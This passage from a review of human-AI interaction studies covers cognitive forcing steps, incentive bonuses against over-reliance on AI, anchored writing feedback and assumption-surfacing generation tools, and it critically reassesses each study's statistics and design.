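People who enjoy thinking also preferred seeing the explanation at once to being forced to think first (3.75 compared with 3.44), perhaps because they would rather decide for themselves when to think hard. People who enjoy thinking less showed no such preference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving them stricter steps, since they seem to need more prompting and not to mind it.

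### Questioning an AI's plan

Many people now ask an AI for a whole report, which is a much larger task than choosing an ingredient. Some tools first show the steps the AI plans to take, so that users can spot a misunderstanding early. But people can accept a sensible-looking plan without thinking, just as they can any other output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) therefore tested steps that force users to think about the plan before they accept it.

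The researchers gave 214 people five writing jobs, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. For each job, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had made in advance. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a forcing step, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted feedback that accepted faulty work as over-reliance.

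One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to name the most critical step and work out what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

Over-reliance was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among those who asked "what if". The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from people who had no forcing step. The raw results therefore don't establish that either exercise reduces over-reliance compared with no exercise.

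In a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for differences between people, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45). However, the model ranks all four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw results. It also estimates that people were more accurate on the faulty plans, whereas the raw results show that they were less accurate. Both reversals would occur if the model had been set up by mistake to predict inaccurate feedback. If so, the odds ratio would favour the assumptions exercise, but only a corrected analysis can confirm this.

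The effect on trust is also uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues treated a changed readiness rating as a sign that people had adjusted their trust. People changed their ratings more often after looking for assumptions than after clicking "Proceed", but the difference was no longer significant after statistical adjustment. The measure also counts changes in either direction, so it can't show whether trust became more accurate.

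Reported workload did not differ significantly between the four groups. People found the assumptions exercise less demanding than the two exercises together, but rated the combination most helpful. The combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so a company that relied on user ratings to choose between these steps would probably choose badly.

### Paying people to use their own judgement

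People may have little reason to think carefully, even when an interface makes them pause. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Thinking Pays Off* that the usual way of rewarding decisions encourages over-reliance even in perfectly rational people who know exactly how good the AI is.

Suppose a worker earns g for a right answer and loses b for a wrong one. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, while solving the problem costs effort worth e. If the AI is right with probability a and the worker with probability h, accepting pays at least as well as solving when

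a ≥ h − e / (g + b)

Without the last term, the worker would follow their own judgement or the AI's, whichever was more likely to be right. The term lowers the accuracy the AI needs for the worker to do better by accepting its answer. For example, if a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing and avoiding the effort is worth 1p, the required accuracy falls by about 17 percentage points. A worker who would be right 80% of the time then does slightly better by accepting the answer of an AI that is right only 64% of the time.

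Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, but whether it is one depends on how much a correct answer is worth to the employer. If it is worth only 6p, the worker is right to save the effort, since 16 percentage points of extra accuracy would be worth less than 1p. The incentives are misaligned when a correct answer is worth much more to the employer, or to a patient, than to the worker.

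A bonus for solving a problem correctly without the AI can correct the imbalance. In the formula, the ideal bonus is e / h, or 1.25p for this worker. To test such bonuses, the researchers had 180 people classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the image themselves.

A third of the participants earned 6p for each right answer, however they reached it. Another third earned 3p, plus a static bonus of 3p whenever they solved an image correctly themselves. The rest earned 3p, plus a dynamic bonus of 6p that was available only when the AI was unsure. Everyone could earn the same maximum.

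| | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where the AI usually did better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted it where people usually did better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

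(The percentages give more weight to participants whose results were more precise.)

Both bonuses made people rely on the AI much less. People could also game the static bonus by reading the AI's answer, choosing to solve the image and entering the same answer to collect the extra money. One participant said they would "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment" when they agreed with the AI. Some matching answers were honest, since people who solve more images will also agree with the AI more often.

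The dynamic bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues report this as highly significant (t = 5.04), but with two groups of 60 people, an effect this small (d = 0.09) would normally give a t of about 0.5. Their weighting seems to have inflated the test statistics. Accuracy rose more on images where people usually beat the AI, from 49.9% to 57.3%, but even that gain would not be significant in an ordinary test. The drop in reliance is far too large to be chance, but the improvement in team results is not well established.

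People with the dynamic bonus also worked more slowly and reported a higher mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 for people who had no bonus.

The bonuses also reduced reliance most where the AI was usually better, probably because they were too generous. With the static bonus, the worker in the example would earn an average of 3.8p by solving an image and 3p by accepting an answer certain to be right. To set the bonus correctly, an employer must know how much effort each decision takes and how good each person is at it, and few employers know this. Pay combined with feedback worked better in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, perhaps because the money rewarded right answers rather than independence from the AI.

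### Comments in the margin

For writers, losing the sense that the text is theirs may be a bigger problem than missing errors, and even a good suggestion can cause it. Question mode and delayed access to AI both deal with this by making people contribute ideas. Other designs change how the AI's help appears on the page.

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that places an AI's feedback beside the passages it concerns, like a colleague's comments in a shared document. If a writer asks it to find changes in verb tense, for example, GPT-4o has to quote the exact words that each comment refers to. If those words occur more than once, the system adds the surrounding sentence, then the paragraph, until the location is unique. It discards comments whose quotations don't match the text.

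The researchers compared this tool with an ordinary chat window. Twenty-two students revised four sample essays, spending eight minutes on each. They used each tool on two essays, improving the language of one and the structure of the other.

| | Chat | Anchored comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, language | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, structure | 186 | 69 |
| Share of the essay changed, language | 22.5% | 6.8% |
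| Felt like the main contributor to the revision | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Felt in control | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand | 51.8 | 80.7 |

Chat users often replaced whole passages, including parts that needed no change. One "kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay". When comments were anchored to specific passages, students made smaller edits and decided on them one at a time. They felt more like the main contributor and found the work no more frustrating, but much more demanding (d = 1.01).

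Lou and colleagues call the extra effort a "desirable difficulty", a term from learning research for obstacles that slow people down but help them remember. Their experiment did not test whether students learned anything. It also contained no planted errors, so it can't show that anchored comments reduce over-reliance. The researchers write that revision quality was similar with both tools, but the only evidence they report is the students' rating of their own performance.

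The students were also revising other people's essays, so their answers concern ownership of a revision, not of a text they had written themselves. The effect could be larger when writers revise their own work, because a rewrite from a chat window would replace words they had chosen. It could also be smaller, because people who care about their text may be less willing to paste a rewrite over it.

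### Suggestions that sound like the writer

Zhang and colleagues put several protective features into one writing tool. The AI made suggestions only when asked, limited each to one sentence and showed it in grey until the writer accepted it. For cover letters, it played "Emma", a coach for style and tone. For half of the participants, it also imitated the style of a sample of their earlier writing.

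The researchers turned these features into five recommendations for designers. But every AI-assisted task included the on-request button, the short suggestions and the grey text, so the experiment can't show what effect any of them had. People felt less ownership with AI even with all three in place. The coach appeared only with cover letters, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the task's.

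Imitating the writer's style is the only feature with direct evidence, because Zhang and colleagues assigned it at random. It raised ownership by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, close to half of the loss associated with AI, and had no detectable effect on workload or text quality. But only people in the imitation group had provided a writing sample, and knowing that the AI was using their own style may have raised their ownership even if the imitation was poor. Draxler and colleagues controlled for this in their small postcard experiment and found no detectable effect.

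This feature has the opposite effect to cognitive forcing. When the AI's text sounded like them, writers accepted about five percentage points more of it and felt more ownership. That is welcome if the text expresses what they mean. But a familiar style gives people one less reason to examine a sentence, which could make an AI's error easier to miss. It could also lead them to mistake the AI's ideas for their own, as participants in Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment often did.

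### Correcting the AI's assumptions before it generates anything

Someone who asks an image generator for a picture of a cat's party leaves most of the picture undecided. The generator decides the rest, and its first attempt can shape everything the person asks for next. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes a tool from Google DeepMind that shows people these decisions in advance.

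The tool turns a request into a diagram. Solid outlines mark things the user mentioned, such as a cat, and dashed outlines mark things the AI has added, such as a patio. Users can change either kind, along with details such as the lighting or the breed of cat. The tool also asks questions with three to five possible answers, plus a "You Decide" button for choices the user would rather leave to the AI. It generates an image, story or video only after these steps.

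Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried the tool for 30 minutes. They rated its effects from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The average ratings were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership, and 2.75 for authorship (willingness to claim public credit). All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. One designer said the questions revealed "the things I didn't think through".

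Half of the participants felt a lot of ownership of the result, while others felt almost none. One participant who felt almost none said that every step had offered options, and that by the end they were unsure whether the result was what they had originally wanted. This resembles the experiments in which choosing among an AI's proposals did little to increase people's sense of ownership. A menu of assumptions may help people express an idea they already have, but steer people without one towards the AI's idea.

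The study involved eight colleagues and had no comparison group, so it can only suggest what to test next, which is how Wang and Pushkarna present it. A proper test could ask people to describe the picture they have in mind, then randomly assign them to use either this tool or an ordinary prompt box. Comparing each result with the description would show whether the tool helps people get what they wanted.

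### Friction in daily use

All of these experiments lasted about an hour or less. Over months, people may learn to get through a forcing step without thinking, for example by typing any first answer to reach the AI's, looking at their phone during a 30-second wait or clicking the first assumption on the list. Holstein and colleagues' participants found a way around the static bonus in only five minutes. The plan experiment is more hopeful, because people looked into the assumptions behind more steps than they had to, although the chance to earn a bonus for good feedback may have encouraged them.

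A forcing step probably stays effective longer when people use what it produces. A writer who drafts three ideas can put them in the final text, so the effort isn't wasted even if the AI's ideas are better. A delay produces nothing unless the person chooses to think. Employers could test this by keeping a forcing step for six months and occasionally planting a harmless error to see whether people still catch it.

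Whether companies will offer such steps depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues expect systems with cognitive forcing to attract fewer users. Someone who wants a quick answer can switch to a rival's faster chatbot, and the company that loses the customer gains nothing from the errors it prevented. But a bank or hospital that buys software for its staff bears many of the consequences of their errors and can require them to use a slower tool.

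Consumer companies may still adopt designs that encourage thinking if users see them as useful features. Lou and colleagues note that Grammarly and ChatGPT's Canvas already attach suggestions to passages of text, though Canvas users have to select the passage first. In the plan experiment's separate interviews, ten of the 12 people wanted at least one of the forcing exercises in their everyday tools. But this is easy to say to a researcher, and some of the ten might turn the feature off before a deadline.

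### When the AI is nearly always right

Forcing looks less attractive as AI improves. In the meal experiment, it raised people's success at finding the right ingredient by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, forcing would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. The 5-point loss is uncertain, but forcing takes time even if the true loss is zero.

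| | Meals per extra right ingredient | Waiting time at 30 seconds a meal |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong 25% of the time | 21 | about 11 minutes |
| AI wrong 3% of the time | 175 | about 88 minutes |

An error rate of 3% is close to the best models' rate on a single try at Kelly and colleagues' easy questions. Waiting 88 minutes to avoid one mistake may be reasonable if the mistake is a wrong drug dose, but it is hard to justify if the mistake is a poor choice of vegetable.

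Forcing could still be worthwhile if it were used only when the AI was likely to be wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues propose. Suppose an AI that is wrong 3% of the time marks a tenth of its answers as uncertain, and those include two thirds of its errors. Then 20% of the marked answers would be wrong. Pausing only on those answers would take about 13 minutes for each error avoided, and people would see the other 90% immediately. They might also take an occasional interruption more seriously than a constant one. But there would be no pause for the remaining third of the errors, and people might take that as a sign that the answer was safe.

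This approach requires reliable estimates of the AI's uncertainty and people who can do better than the AI when it is unsure. People working without AI found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so people using it had something to gain from stopping to think.

Friction that protects ownership can be useful even when the AI always writes well. A writer may want comments on her own draft of a wedding speech but a finished text for a routine email. A tool that offers both can let her decide each time how much of the work to do herself.
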